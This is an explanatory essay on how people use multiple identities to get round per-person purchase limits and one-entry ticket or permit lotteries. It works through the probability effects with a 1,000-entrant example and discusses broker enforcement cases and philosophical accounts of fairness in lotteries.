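# Getting round per-person purchase limits and one-entry lotteries with multiple identities

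## What purchase limits, one-entry lotteries and identity checks are for

A per-person purchase limit restricts how many units of a scarce good one person may buy. A one-entry lottery gives each person a single chance in a draw. Ticket sellers and shops use both, and so do public bodies that hand out visas, hiking permits and office appointments. Both rely on the organiser, who sells or gives out the good and sets the rules, to tell one person from another. People get round them by buying or entering under multiple identities.

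Suppose a hall has 100 tickets to sell at $20. A thousand people want one, so the hall holds a draw with one entry each, which gives everybody one chance in ten. If one of them enters under 50 names, the draw has 1,049 entries. That person can expect to win nearly five tickets, while everyone else's chance falls slightly below one in ten. Whether and how this wrongs the other 999 depends partly on why the hall held a draw.

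### Why the price is low

The hall could have avoided the problem by charging more. At what economists call the market-clearing price, people want to buy exactly as many tickets as are on sale, so there is no need to ration them. The Congressional Research Service's *Tickets for Live Entertainment Events* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes sellers who usually try to maximize revenue but deliberately price some events below the market-clearing price.

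Tickets can resell for far more than face value. Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, compared face values with eBay resale prices for good seats at concerts in 2007. The tickets had an average face value of $145 and resold for an average of $136 more. As far back as early 1868, $2 tickets for a Charles Dickens reading in New York reportedly resold for as much as $20. Economists have long found such low pricing odd, because performers give up money that resellers then collect. Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller, began trying auctions in 2003. The auctions roughly doubled what artists earned from the auctioned seats and nearly eliminated resale profits, but in 2017 Bhave and Budish could not find any tour still using them. They guess that fans like the simplicity of a posted price and that many people find auctioning tickets distasteful.

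*Event Ticket Sales* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists five reasons artists and promoters give of their own. Some artists want fans of every income to be able to come, and some want the keenest fans near the stage instead of the richest. The other three reasons are commercial. Artists do not want to look greedy, a sold-out show helps sell the next one, and a full house buys more merchandise. Public bodies often charge nothing. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) studied visa interviews, driving-licence appointments and similar services, where the political aim is that access should not depend on income.

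### Queue, limit and lottery

Once the price no longer decides who gets the good, something else has to.

A queue, or first-come, first-served sale, rewards people for coming early and shuts out those who cannot spare the time, but it is still popular. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986), in *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, asked 191 adults in and around Vancouver how a football team should allocate scarce tickets. Of these, 68% considered a queue the fairest way, 28% a lottery and 4% an auction, while 75% considered an auction the least fair. The ranking by economic efficiency is the reverse, because an auction gives the tickets to whoever will pay most, while hours spent in line benefit nobody. *Does everyone have a price?* (2025), a paper on attitudes to price discrimination, contrasts the economist's concern with monetary value with a common idea of fairness as equal chances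 regardless of wealth.

Six studies by Franklin Shaddy and Anuj Shah, reported in UCLA Anderson Review's *Fairness in the Allocation of Scarce Goods and Services*, suggest why a queue can seem fairer than a lottery, even though a lottery gives more exactly equal chances. Participants wanted goods to go to the people who want or need them most, and they took waiting as good evidence of wanting because everyone has the same number of hours in a day. They rated having to apply in person for food assistance as less fair when they learned that some applicants had jobs during the application hours. A lottery gives no evidence of who wants the good, and Shaddy and Shah suspect that it seems fairest where everyone's need is about equal, as on a transplant list.

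People in Vancouver in 1986 presumably had a physical queue in mind, where a person can stand in only one place. Such a queue largely enforces a limit of one place per person, though someone reportedly paid a boy $30 in gold for a good spot in the line for Dickens. Online, the fastest request wins, and software is faster than a person typing. Hakimov and colleagues describe scalpers, firms that grab free appointments and resell them, charging up to $500 for a slot at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai.

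A per-person limit spreads a good among more buyers. With a limit of two, the hall's 100 tickets reach at least 50 buyers, but nobody can buy more than two, whether for resale or for a family of six. A limit does not by itself decide who gets to buy, so organisers pair it with a queue or a draw. LA28, the organising committee of the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, drew lots for time slots in which to buy and let each registered person buy up to 12 tickets.

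A lottery gives every entry the same chance, regardless of the entrant's money or stamina. The usual complaint is that people who badly want a ticket have no better odds than those who don't. Counting one person as several damages a lottery more directly than other methods, because only the number of entries affects the odds and extra entries are easy to submit. Hakimov and colleagues recommend replacing the online queue with a draw, but warn that without identity checks a scalper could flood the draw with fake applications and win virtually every slot.

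### What the organiser counts

Every limit applies to a unit of count, such as a person, household, account or payment card. In *Lotteries for Shared Experiences*, Arnosti and Bonet (2022) write that an organiser who suspects duplicate applications should deal with them before anything else. Their analysis then assumes there are no duplicates, which is reasonable for their purpose but leaves the organiser to work out how to deal with them. For the US diversity visa, which goes to 55,000 people a year, the government can ask for official identification. Where less is at stake, organisers usually tie each entry to an e-mail address, a phone number or a social media account.

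E-mail addresses, payment cards and postal addresses are imperfect stand-ins for a person. Someone with three e-mail addresses may count as three people, while a couple who share a card may count as one. For its 2026 World Cup draw, FIFA limited each household to four tickets per match and 40 in total. FIFA's *How many tickets can I purchase if my application is successful* explains that purchases linked to the same postal address count towards the same household's limit. Four flatmates who barely know each other would therefore count as one household, and a family with a second home could pass as two. The draw received more than 500 million requests, according to SuperSport's *FIFA World Cup received more than 500 million ticket requests*, but one applicant could request tickets to several matches, so the total is a poor guide to how many people wanted to go.

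The organiser also chooses which unit to count, and the same conduct can be proper under one unit and an abuse under another. Both members of a married couple may enter the visa lottery, and if either wins, both may immigrate, so the couple gets two chances at what is for them a single prize. The Big Sur Marathon in California runs a draw for groups and asks one leader to enter for each group. Its winners in 2019 included two teams called "Taylor's" with different leaders, and teams called "What the Hill?" and "What the Hill?!". Arnosti and Bonet take these to be groups that entered more than once. Nobody seems to have needed a false name, and the entries were extra only because the organiser meant to allow one entry per group.

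### Whose name is on the entry

One possibility is that the hall's 50 entries used fabricated identities, meaning names that belong to nobody. Ticket brokers have allegedly used such identities on a large scale. In 2021 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought cases partly over hundreds of fictitious Ticketmaster accounts and credit cards.

The names might also belong to real people who are not going to the concert. Someone who enters 49 cousins and colleagues, intending to keep any tickets won in their names, is using borrowed identities, whether or not those people agreed. *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms* (Pan, Mazorra and colleagues, 2024) describes an everyday version, in which a participant asks a friend to take part on their behalf.

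But suppose the 49 all want to hear the concert, have asked a friend who is good with websites to fill in the forms, and will use the tickets themselves. They are represented entrants, like the runners in a marathon group whose leader submits its single entry. The hall would receive the same 50 forms from the same laptop, but each form would represent a different person who wants to go.

Computer scientists call identities Sybils when one party controls several of them and passes them off as separate participants. The term fits fabricated and borrowed identities, but it fits represented entrants poorly because they really are separate people. John Douceur introduced it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and credited Brian Zill with suggesting it. It alludes to *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman treated for multiple personality disorder.

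Douceur was writing about networks of computers that store files or do calculations for one another. Such a network keeps copies on several machines so that no single bad one can do much harm, but this fails if the several machines are secretly one. Douceur separates the entity, the actual machine or person, from the identities it presents, which are all that anyone at a distance can observe. He shows that even if each identity must complete a task that uses up computing power, a machine with fifty times the power of the weakest permitted participant can pass as fifty participants. More generally, without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, one entity can always pose as several, except under assumptions that no large network meets.

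Douceur adds that many systems implicitly rely on such an authority, for instance on whoever assigns internet addresses. A ticket seller that allows one entry per phone number similarly relies on the phone companies, which never agreed to give each person only one number.

So besides catching cheats, identity checks are much of what lets an organiser share out a good by means other than price. Pan and colleagues prove a strict version of this for a single item and bidders whose identities are unverified. They consider methods that always give the item to someone, treat bidders alike, charge nothing to a bidder who offers nothing, and make honest bidding everyone's best course whatever the others do. The only such method under which a bidder never gains from an extra identity is an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The proof does not carry over to the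 hall, which has many tickets and buyers who want one each. Some lotteries also meet the conditions if the requirement is only that extra identities bring no gain on average against honest rivals. Still, the result gives some idea of how much a low price and a fair draw depend on counting each person only once.

### Fairness and business

A limit can serve fairness in two ways that are easily confused. It can give people an equal chance of getting a good, or it can spread the good among more people. Each applicant for a permit to hike Half Dome, in Yosemite National Park, may ask for up to six. That can give every applicant the same chance while the permits reach fewer parties than they could. A members-only sale with a limit of one can spread the good widely among members, but it gives non-members no chance to buy.

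Other limits and checks have little to do with fairness. GAO found that credit card companies sometimes give an event free marketing in return for early access for their cardholders. The card check in such a presale exists to reward the card company's customers. Presales took an average of 38% of the tickets for the highest-grossing concerts at selected New York venues between 2012 and 2015. Registration also gives the organiser a list of people who want to buy. A shop that offers new customers one discount each is practising price discrimination, which means charging different people different prices for the same thing. If the shop has plenty of stock, a customer who opens a second account to get the discount again costs the shop some money but takes nothing from other customers.

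The hall is different because its tickets run out. It may have mixed motives, and perhaps it holds the draw mostly for goodwill. But that goodwill depends on people believing the draw is fair, and the 999 people entered on that understanding.

### The alarm clock

A woman may want a ticket just as much as the person with 50 entries. She learns how the website works beforehand, sets an alarm for the minute the sale opens, and enters once.

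In a first-come, first-served sale, a buyer who sets an alarm can get a ticket that someone slower would have had. The alarm doesn't help her in a draw. FIFA processed all its applications together, and a spokesperson for the Los Angeles Olympics told LAist that registration time made no difference. Knowing the rules may still help her, because FIFA's *How many applications can I submit for the Random Selection Draw* says applicants could improve their chances by agreeing to accept a different category of seat. In each case she is competing harder, but still as one entrant.

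Yet the slower buyer who misses out because of her alarm goes without one ticket, and so does a displaced entrant in the hall's draw, meaning someone who would have had a ticket but for the extra entries. If only one of them has a grievance, something other than the size of the loss must explain it.

One explanation of why it is wrong to enter a draw 50 times is that it takes away the equal chance owed to everyone in the draw. Another is that it is cheating, because the person breaks a rule that the others keep and profits from their keeping it. A third is that it is deceitful, since the person uses each false name to make the organiser believe that someone different is applying. The opposing view is that multiple entry is ordinary competition, no worse in itself than setting an alarm clock, and that an organiser who wants to stop it should design a better draw.

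## How extra entries change everyone else's chances

In the hall's draw for 100 tickets, one of the 1,000 entrants, the evader, files 50 entries. The other 999 people still have one each, so the total is 999 + 50 = 1,049.

The hall draws 100 of the 1,049 entries at random, so everyone who entered once now has a chance of 100/1,049, or about 9.53%. That is 0.47 of a percentage point, or about one twenty-first, lower than the original 10%.

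The evader holds 50 entries, each with a 9.53% chance of winning, and so would win an average of 50 × 100/1,049 = 4.77 tickets over many draws. With a single entry, the average would have been 0.1.

The same steps work for any draw with *n* entrants and *m* tickets in which the evader files *k* entries.

- The total number of entries is *N* = *n* − 1 + *k*.
- Each other entrant's chance falls from *m*/*n* to *m*/*N*.
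- The evader's expected number of tickets rises from *m*/*n* to *mk*/*N*.

The hall gives out 100 tickets either way, so whatever the evader gains on average, the others lose. The evader gains 4.77 − 0.10 = 4.67 tickets. The other 999 people each lose 0.00467 of a ticket, or 4.67 in total. In general, both amounts equal *m*(*n* − 1)(*k* − 1)/(*nN*). So on average, between four and five people miss out on a ticket they would otherwise have won.

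Usually nobody can say who those four or five displaced entrants are. If the hall had put all the entries in a random order and kept the list, it could cross out the 49 extra ones and see who moved up into the first 100 places. Without the list, a losing entrant knows only that there is about one chance in 190 that they were displaced.

### The chance of winning at least once

An evader who just wants to get into the concert cares less about the average than about the risk of getting nothing. To leave the evader with nothing, the hall has to miss all 50 entries 100 times in a row. On the first draw, 999 of the 1,049 entries belong to other people. If the hall misses, 998 of the remaining 1,048 do, and so on down to 900 of 950 on the hundredth draw. Multiplying those 100 fractions together gives about 0.6%, so the evader gets at least one ticket with a probability of about 99.4%. The general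 formula is

1 − [(*N* − *k*)/*N* × (*N* − *k* − 1)/(*N* − 1) × … × (*N* − *k* − *m* + 1)/(*N* − *m* + 1)],

with one fraction in the brackets for each of the *m* tickets.

| Entries the evader files | Each other entrant's chance | Evader's expected tickets | Evader's chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 9.99% | 0.20 | 19% |
| 10 | 9.91% | 0.99 | 65% |
| 50 | 9.53% | 4.77 | 99.4% |
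| 500 | 6.67% | 33.4 | almost 100% |

A second entry nearly doubles the evader's chance and lowers each other entrant's chance by a hundredth of a percentage point. No other entrant would be likely to notice until the evader had submitted hundreds of entries.

In a more crowded draw, the same 50 entries raise the evader's chance by less and lower each other applicant's chance by much less. Arnosti and Bonet report that in 2016 the lottery for the musical *Hamilton* received about 10,000 applications a day for 21 tickets. Applicants could ask for two tickets, but if each had wanted only one, someone with 50 entries would have raised their own chance of a ticket from about 0.2% to about 10% and lowered everyone else's by about 0.001 percentage points.

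### If each person may win only once

Suppose the hall can recognise the evader when the tickets are collected, lets each person keep only one, and passes any surplus to the next entry in the random order. The evader still has a 99.4% chance of a ticket. The other 999 people share the remaining 99 or so, so each has a 9.91% chance. Their loss shrinks from 0.47 of a percentage point to 0.09. More entries would barely increase that loss, because even a million would win the evader only one ticket, leaving the others with 99 tickets and still a 9.91% chance each.

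If the hall cancels the surplus tickets without redrawing them, the other entrants' chance stays at 9.53%, and on average nearly four tickets go to nobody.

Tickets can go to waste in this way even when nobody uses a false name. Arnosti and Bonet analyse draws in which every member of a party applies for enough tickets for the whole party. The party's chance of success is then roughly proportional to its size, and if two members win, the second set of tickets is surplus. They propose giving larger requests a lower chance, so that a party of four who each ask for four tickets is as likely to be drawn next as a couple who each ask for two. This would not stop the hall's evader, who can enter 50 times and ask for one ticket each time.

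Unlike the hall's evader, a scalper doesn't want the good at all. In the model of booking systems by Hakimov and colleagues, *n* real people apply for *m* appointments and a scalper adds *Q* fake applications. Each real person's chance is then *m*/(*n* + *Q*), which gets close to zero as *Q* grows. But the scalper makes money only by moving a slot from a fake name to a customer's. In a first-come, first-served system, scalpers do this by cancelling the booking and instantly rebooking it. In the draw that Hakimov and colleagues propose, a cancelled slot goes into the next round, where anyone may win it. When they tested this draw in the laboratory, fewer than 20% of the participants playing scalpers entered the market in the final round, and those who did made no profit.

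This removes the scalper's motive, but any fake applications would still lower everyone's chances. The model also allows an outcome in which the scalper threatens to flood the draw unless somebody buys, and a few people who badly want an appointment pay. Hakimov and colleagues consider the conditions for this unrealistic.

### A queue with a cap

Now suppose the hall sells its tickets first come, first served, with a cap of two per person. The first person to arrive can buy two tickets with one identity, or up to 50 × 2 = 100 with 50 identities, which is the whole hall. In general, with a cap of *c*, the first arrival can buy up to *kc* tickets using *k* identities, or the entire stock if that is smaller.

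In the draw, 50 entries won fewer than five tickets on average, because they competed with 999 others. In the queue, someone at the front is served before everyone else, so each extra identity can buy its full allowance. The loss also falls on different people. If every buyer takes two tickets, the next 49 in line each lose a pair they would certainly have had. Those further back lose nothing, because the tickets would have run out before their turn.

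Brokers seem to come fairly close to buying as many tickets as their accounts allow. In a suit against the broker Key Investment Group, the FTC alleges that the firm and its executives used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert on the 2023 Eras Tour. The limit was six tickets, so 49 accounts could have bought 294. In a case that another broker, Elite Events, settled in 2026, the FTC alleged that the firm used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert with the same limit, out of a possible 450. Someone presumably still sat in most of those seats, but the people who would have bought the tickets at the original price had to pay more or stay at home.

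### How far an alarm clock can go

Suppose the first 50 buyers in the queue take two tickets each, which is all the tickets, and the woman who set an alarm would otherwise have been 51st. With the alarm she is first, so the buyer who would have been 50th is now 51st and loses two tickets. By comparison, an evader who files two entries in the draw takes, on average, about a tenth of a ticket from all the other entrants combined.

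Even an honest entry slightly lowers other people's chances, so that effect alone does not distinguish false entries from legitimate ones. In a draw for 100 places, 999 entrants each have a 10.01% chance, and one more entrant lowers it to 10%. Organisers may also have good reasons to give some people extra chances. Hakimov and colleagues suggest that applicants who keep losing could get one chance for each round they have waited. Someone with five such chances lowers everyone else's chances as much as someone who enters under five false names.

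John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's loss, and that the losers have no right to be spared it. He thought society should step in only when the winner has used fraud, treachery or force, regardless of how much the others lost.

Competing harder also seems to differ from using extra identities in that the limit caps its effect. However early the woman gets up and however well she knows the website, she can take only two tickets and so displace at most two people. The draw is stricter still, because effort cannot raise an entrant's chance above everyone else's. The evader's maximum is *kc*, but the evader chooses *k*, so only the stock of tickets and the cost of another identity limit it.

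This ceiling comes from the purchase limit. In a sale without one, a quick buyer could take all 100 tickets under a single real name. The limit applies to each person separately, so it spreads the tickets around but doesn't guarantee anyone a ticket. Fifty early risers shut out a late buyer just as completely as one evader with 50 accounts does.

Bounded and unbounded displacement therefore differ in how much damage they could do, and in a given case the bounded kind may do more. A person who files just one extra entry exceeds the limit but displaces far less than the person who set an alarm clock. Anyone who thinks the extra entry is wrong and the alarm clock is fine needs a reason why exceeding the limit matters in itself.

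### If everyone files 50 entries

Suppose all 1,000 people copy the evader. The draw now has 50,000 entries, each with a chance of 100/50,000, or 0.2%. Each person's 50 entries win 50 × 0.2% = 10% of a ticket on average, the same as at the start. If nobody may win twice, each person's chance of getting in is again exactly 10%. If people may win more than once, it is about 9.5%, because roughly five of the 100 tickets go to people who already have one.

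Each person has also had to file 49 extra entries. At two minutes each, all 49,000 extra entries take more than 1,600 hours. But it makes no sense for one person to stop alone, since someone who goes back to one entry while the other 999 keep filing 50 has only a one in 500 chance of winning.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, work out where such an arms race stops. In their example, participants share a reward in proportion to the number of identities each presents, and each identity costs something to create. If the reward is 10, each identity costs 0.1 and other people present three identities, a player gains 2.4 after costs with one identity and 3.8 with two. If identities cost nothing, adding another always increases the player's gain, so the race never stops.

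If identities cost something and all *n* players behave alike, each ends up with about *R*(*n* − 1)/(*an*²) identities, where *R* is the total reward and *a* is the cost of one identity. Multiplying by *n* and *a* gives the players' combined spending, *R*(*n* − 1)/*n*. With 1,000 players, that is 99.9% of the total reward.

In the hall, the formula gives 50 entries per person when the benefit of winning a ticket is about 500 times the cost of an entry, for example when a ticket is worth $50 more than its price and an entry costs 10 cents. Each person then spends about $5 on entries for a one-in-ten chance of a $50 benefit. Together they spend nearly $5,000 to compete for a total benefit of $5,000, and none of that spending goes to the hall.

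The waste is smaller if each further identity costs more than the last. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the same fraction, (*n* − 1)/*n*, for such contests when costs rise in proportion to effort, and half that when costs rise with the square of effort. The second case may better describe an ordinary fan, who already has one phone number but would have to go to some trouble to get a fiftieth. A broker who buys accounts in bulk probably doesn't pay more for each additional one.

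Competing harder can also set off a race. If everyone in the queue gets up an hour earlier, the hall still sells 100 tickets, and a thousand people have lost an hour's sleep. A one-entry draw appeals partly because it avoids that race, but people who enter under extra identities start a new one.

The model also assumes that everyone is willing to file extra entries. If most people file only one because the rules require it, the extra entries don't cancel out, and the evader's 4.67 extra tickets come from the people who followed the rules.

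## The view that it takes away other people's equal chances

Additional honest entrants also lower other people's chances. If 49 more real fans had entered the hall's draw in place of the evader's 49 extra entries, the other 999 people would have had the same 9.53% chance and no grounds for complaint.

People who think the evader takes away equal chances must be objecting to the inequality itself, not only to the drop in other people's chances. In the concert lottery, 999 people each had a 9.53% chance of getting in, while one person with no better reason to be there had a 99.4% chance. If the hall lets each person win only once, the others' chances fall much less, but the gap between them and the evader stays almost as wide.

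One of the 999 might say, "I wanted to go as much as you did, and I accepted that I might lose because you were running the same risk. But you arranged things so that you were very unlikely to lose, and left the risk to the rest of us."

### Claims, and chances in place of tickets

Much of the philosophical debate about fair lotteries starts from John Broome's account of fairness in *Fairness* (1990–91). Broome calls a reason for giving someone a good a "claim" only if it is a duty owed to that person. A doctor might treat a nurse first because the nurse can then help other patients, but the benefit to those patients does not give the nurse a claim. Claims can come from need, rights such as property, or a debt of gratitude. For Broome, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims get equal amounts, and weaker claims get less but still get something.

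This makes fairness strictly a matter of comparison. If two people have equal claims to a cake, it is fair to give them half each, but it is also fair to give them a crumb each or to throw the cake away. Piller (2017), in *Treating Broome Fairly*, stresses that Broome does think people ought to satisfy claims, but as a moral requirement separate from fairness.

Two people can't share one concert seat. If they have equal claims to it, Broome's remedy is to draw lots, which gives each of them a chance at the seat as "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". The draw is still somewhat unfair, because one person gets the seat and the other gets nothing. It is fairer than just giving the seat to one of them, but less fair than leaving it empty. Broome would hold the draw when the good of filling the seat outweighs the remaining unfairness, which it won't always do. Piller imagines children who would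 rather give up a Sunday outing than toss a coin for it and see a sibling win, and thinks that on Broome's theory they have a point.

Philosophers dispute what "surrogate satisfaction" means. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager hold that a lottery really divides the good. With *G* units and *P* people, each person gets a *G*/*P* chance of a unit, which in the hall is 100/1,000. Piller argues that several critics have mistaken this view for Broome's. When two people halve a cake, nothing is left over, but when they each take an even chance of a seat, there is still a whole seat for one of them to sit in. As Piller reads Broome, an equal chance is one respect in which the organiser can treat people equally even though the outcome is unequal, rather than a small share of the ticket.

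The evader has acted unfairly on both readings. If a draw is a way of dividing the tickets, the evader has taken a much larger share. If it is a way of treating people equally, the evader has spoiled the only kind of equal treatment the hall could offer.

### Why a draw and not some other method

In 2007 Brighton and Hove council, in the south of England, caused an outcry by deciding to allocate school places by lottery. Saunders (2008) defended the lottery in *The Equality of Lotteries*. When two children have equal claims to one place, an equal chance replaces the equal share that neither can have. Saunders applies the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a proposed procedure. People with equal claims can reasonably reject any procedure that gives them a smaller chance than others, but they have no such reason to reject a fair draw. By this test, the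 999 other entrants could reasonably have rejected a rule that gave one person 50 entries and everyone else one.

Saunders allows that natural events can sometimes take the place of a lottery. If something valuable falls from the sky, and nobody can tell where it will land, whoever is nearest may as well keep it. Giving school places to the nearest children would be fair in the same way if schools were placed at random and families couldn't move. But families with money buy houses near good schools.

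Saunders takes a similar view of "first come, first served." Queuing time may sometimes reflect need, but there is usually no merit in being first, and the rule is mostly defensible as a rough natural lottery. On this view, a woman who sets an alarm to join the queue early also makes the chances unequal, which is a problem for anyone who wants to condemn extra identities but excuse alarms. A defender of equal chances has to say either that her alarm is slightly unfair or that the queue has some other purpose, such as finding out who is keen enough to get up. The problem doesn't arise in a draw, where getting up early makes no difference.

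Someone who holds this view can still condemn a buyer at the front of the queue who uses 50 accounts to buy all the tickets, but the objection is then more about shares of tickets than about chances. If everyone has an equal claim, giving 50 people two tickets each comes closer to satisfying those claims in proportion than giving one person 100.

Another defence of lotteries is that they keep bad reasons out of a decision. Stone recounts in *On Fair Lotteries* (2008) that James Watson and Francis Crick tossed a coin to decide whose name should come first on their paper about DNA. Nobody can control a fairly tossed coin, so neither vanity nor seniority could decide the order. According to Spiekermann's *Good Reasons for Losers*, Stone's later work calls this the "sanitizing" effect of a lottery. George Sher made a related point in *What Makes a Lottery Fair?* (1980). Someone who picks a winner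 arbitrarily may be impartial, but may also be following a preference without admitting it, and a lottery removes that doubt. Some readers also take Sher to give each claimant a veto over any procedure that favours someone else. The 999 would presumably use that veto against the evader.

A lottery can keep bad reasons out even if the actual chances are unequal. Saunders points out that a bent coin will do, so long as the person calling heads or tails doesn't know which way it is bent. The evader's draw is like a toss with a bent coin where one caller does know. The draw still stops the hall's staff from slipping tickets to their friends, but the odds now reflect the evader's preference for themselves, which is the sort of reason a draw is meant to exclude.

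### The argument step by step

The case against the evader can be set out as follows.

1. Every entrant has an equally strong claim to a ticket.
2. There are fewer tickets than claims, and nobody can divide a ticket.
3. In that situation, fairness requires that each claimant have an equal chance of a ticket.
4. The hall's draw gives the claimants equal chances only if they all have the same number of entries.
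5. The evader files more entries than anyone else, though the evader's claim is no stronger.
6. Knowingly depriving people of an equal chance that fairness requires wrongs them, unless they agree to it or some weightier reason justifies it.
7. The other entrants have not agreed, and the evader has no such reason.
8. So the evader wrongs each of the other entrants.

This view also applies to false claims in a bankruptcy. Suppose a bankrupt firm owes ten suppliers $1,000 each and has $5,500 left. Each supplier should get $550. If one of them submits a second $1,000 invoice from an invented supplier, the firm will pay $500 on each of 11 invoices. The dishonest supplier will get $1,000, and the other nine will lose $50 each.

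An entry under a made-up identity is like the invented supplier's invoice. If "Pat Smith" doesn't exist, the hall can ignore the entry in that name without ignoring anyone's claim. So only 1,000 of the draw's 1,049 entries represent claims.

Suppose the dishonest supplier had instead sent the same genuine invoice twice. The debt is real, but the payments come out the same as before. Similarly, a fan who enters once from a work e-mail address and once from a home address, both times under their true name, has one real claim that the hall counts twice. An invented name on the second entry would make no difference to how equal the chances are. Anyone who thinks the invented name is worse must have some other reason, such as the lie.

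The argument also has sensible results when everyone copies the evader. If all 1,000 people file 50 entries each, step 5 is false and nobody has taken away anyone else's equal chance, though they have all wasted a lot of time. If 999 people file 50 each and one keeps to the rule, that person has a complaint against the other 999.

Step 6 allows that using extra entries could sometimes be justified. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) thinks that tossing a coin would be the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides the unfairness. So even if the argument works, it shows only that extra entries wrong other people. Something more important could outweigh that wrong, though a concert ticket probably couldn't.

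### Can anyone eat a chance?

After the hall draws the winners, about 900 people have no ticket, and a loser who had a 10% chance is left with no more than one who had a 9.53% chance. David Wasserman made the general point in *Let Them Eat Chances* (1996). In his view, a lottery is worth holding because it expresses impartial respect for the people in it, but it has no fairness value of its own, as Lazenby describes the view in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries* (2014).

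If Wasserman is right, step 3 is doubtful, because the hall expressed its respect by running the draw and the evader's entries don't undo that. The four or five displaced entrants have still lost tickets, but everyone else can complain only about the evader's attitude, which was to act as though one person's wishes counted 50 times.

Lazenby replies that Wasserman can't explain how we think about chances given out one after another. Suppose two people have equal claims to a ticket. Last month an organiser gave one of them a chance of getting one, but that person didn't win. This month the organiser has one more chance to give. Other things being equal, it seems that the other person should get it. That makes sense if having had a chance counts for something, even when it didn't lead to a ticket. If the only point of a chance is to express respect, it is hard to see why last month's should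 matter.

Some intuitions about repeated draws conflict with this, though. Hakimov and colleagues suggested giving applicants better odds the more often they had lost. If a losing chance counts as partial satisfaction, someone who has lost five times has already received more than a newcomer, which seems to imply that the newcomer should go first. Perhaps waiting strengthens a person's claim by more than the lost chances weaken it, but that needs a separate argument.

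Saunders holds that a chance of a benefit is itself a benefit, since nearly everyone would rather have a chance than none, but he concedes that this is disputed. Piller replies to such doubts that Broome's account doesn't depend on chances being good in themselves. The hall treats people equally by giving them equal chances, whatever a chance is worth.

That seems the better reply, but it can't be complete. A hall that gave everyone the same number of entries in last year's draw would also treat them equally, and nobody would care. Equal chances matter because they affect who gets the ticket. The point about bad reasons helps here because it doesn't require a chance that loses to have any value. The entrants wanted the tickets to go to people nobody had favoured, and the evader favoured one of the entrants.

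Lazenby agrees with Broome that chances matter to fairness, but ranks them strictly below the fairness of the outcome. On this view, an organiser should first make the outcome as fair as possible and consider chances only to choose between equally fair outcomes. Evasion is still unfair on this view. If all the claims are equal and each winner gets one ticket, any 100 winners make an equally fair outcome, so fairness depends only on the chances. If the evader keeps an average of nearly five tickets, the outcome is less fair as well.

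### When claims are unequal

Step 1 assumes that everyone's claim is equally strong. Hooker (2005) considers unequal claims in *Fairness*, a critique of Broome that shares its title with Broome's own paper. Suppose you need a medicine to save your life, Hooker needs it to save a little finger, and a life is about a thousand times more important. You could hold a lottery that gives you a 999 in 1,000 chance and Hooker the remaining 1 in 1,000, but Hooker finds it completely fair simply to give you the medicine.

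Piller thinks Broome can agree. Suppose two colleagues finish a job early and one of them can go home. If one did 51% of the work, a lottery weighted 51 to 49 seems fair, and it would be harsh to give the other no chance. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, makes the same point about two people who need food, one only slightly less than the other. But if one colleague did 90% of the work, a 90 to 10 lottery carries a real risk of sending the wrong person home. It is then less unfair to give the other no chance. So in Piller's reading, Broome recommends lotteries only where claims are roughly equal. Stone thinks the person with the stronger claim should win however small the difference.

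An evader who has followed the band for thirty years might use this to argue that a devoted fan deserves more than one chance in ten. That may be true, but another fan who has followed the band just as long and entered once has the same claim and far worse odds. The number of entries a person files is very weak evidence of how strong their claim is. An organiser who thinks some claims are stronger can openly give them better odds, as a weighted visa draw does.

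That reply is less convincing when the difference is large. Suppose a clinic holds a draw for its appointments, and one patient has alarming symptoms while the others want routine check-ups. On Hooker's and Lazenby's views, the clinic should see that patient first. If the patient enters twice, the odds move slightly towards the fair result. The patient may be doing something else wrong, such as lying to the clinic. But it is hard to say that the others have lost an equal chance they had a right to, because the clinic should not have been giving them one. The equal-chances argument therefore works only if the organiser was right to treat the entrants as equals.

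Hooker also argues that fairness depends partly on whether people get what they are due. If I owe money to two people and burn it, I have treated them equally, but Hooker doubts that I have treated them fairly. He thinks fairness requires satisfying claims proportionately and as fully as possible. Piller answers that we need some word for the purely comparative idea, whether or not we call it fairness. The disagreement affects how we judge wasted tickets. If the hall cancels the evader's surplus wins and doesn't redraw them, nearly four seats stay empty on average. On Broome's view the empty seats are a waste but add nothing to the unfairness, while on Hooker's they are also unfair to the people who could have sat in them.

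### "You could easily have won"

Spiekermann thinks the organiser of a lottery should be able to give the losers a good reason to accept the result. On this view, it isn't enough that everyone had the same probability of winning. The organiser should also be able to tell each loser, truthfully, that they could easily have won.

"Easily" here refers to how little would have had to be different for the loser to win, not to the odds. In Spiekermann's example, two 50-year-olds compete for something, and the organiser gives it to whichever had the lower number in the lottery for university places that both entered before their studies. Both have forgotten their numbers, so as far as anyone knows their chances are even. But with a different number the loser would have studied in another city, made other friends and perhaps become a rather different person. Being told "you could easily have won"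 is not much comfort if you would have had to be a different person to win. A coin toss is better, because the slightest nudge to the coin would have made the loser win without changing anything else about them.

This requirement gives surprisingly little reason to object to extra entries in a draw. Each loser in the hall's draw could still easily have won, even if the evader had filed a million entries, because a trivial difference in the random selection would have been enough. The organisers can no longer say that the probabilities were fair, which is the other half of the reason Spiekermann wants them to give, but that objection is the same as the equal-chances argument.

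The complaint that others lose their chance counts for more in a queue than in a lottery. If a broker's software takes all 100 tickets in the first second, a fan who was typing would have needed software too, not just a little more luck, to get one. Broome's phrase for this complaint is that winning was "never on the cards".

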